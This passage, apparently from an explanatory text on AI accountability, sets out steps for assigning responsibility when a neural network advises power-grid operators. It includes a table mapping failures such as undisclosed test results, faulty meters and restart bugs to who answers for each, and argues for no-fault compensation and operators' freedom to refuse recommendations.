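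4. **Check that the duty is realistic.** If operators in the simulator can't reject bad advice within seven minutes, a contract that says they must will not prevent a blackout.
5. **Name the forum, the standard and the consequences.** The developer might answer to the company for undisclosed test failures, and the company to the regulator for keeping a network in service after its errors had increased.
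6. **Decide who pays when nobody has failed in a duty.** Compensation should not depend on finding someone to blame.
7. **Repeat the exercise after every change.** Uber removed its second driver and left the remaining one to do both jobs.

Applied to the overloaded line, the result might look like this.

| Failure | Who could know and act | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The load-flow result shows a new overload, and the operator accepts the action anyway | The operator, given training and enough time | The operator, to the company; the company, to the regulator |
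| A meter with a history of faults misleads both the network and the calculation | The company, from maintenance records; the operator only if the screen shows the history | The company, unless the operator ignored a clear warning |
| A retrained network performs worse near one substation | The developer, from its tests; the company, from a shadow deployment | The developer for failing to disclose it, the company for skipping its own check |
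| Restarting the software disables the load-flow check | The integrator, by testing restarts | The integrator, to the company |
| A bad action passes every reasonable check | Nobody | Nobody is to blame; the company pays compensation and investigates |

The last row covers what remains of Matthias's responsibility gap. The company chose to use the network and benefits from it, so it is fairer for the company to bear the loss than for the operator or the people who lost power. The investigation of each such failure should also add a check, so that a repeat would fall under one of the other rows.

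The company should show operators this table before they first use the network and confirm in writing that it will not discipline anyone who followed the procedure. It should also let them refuse a recommendation without having to prove it wrong. Operators who must justify every refusal but never an acceptance will soon stop refusing.
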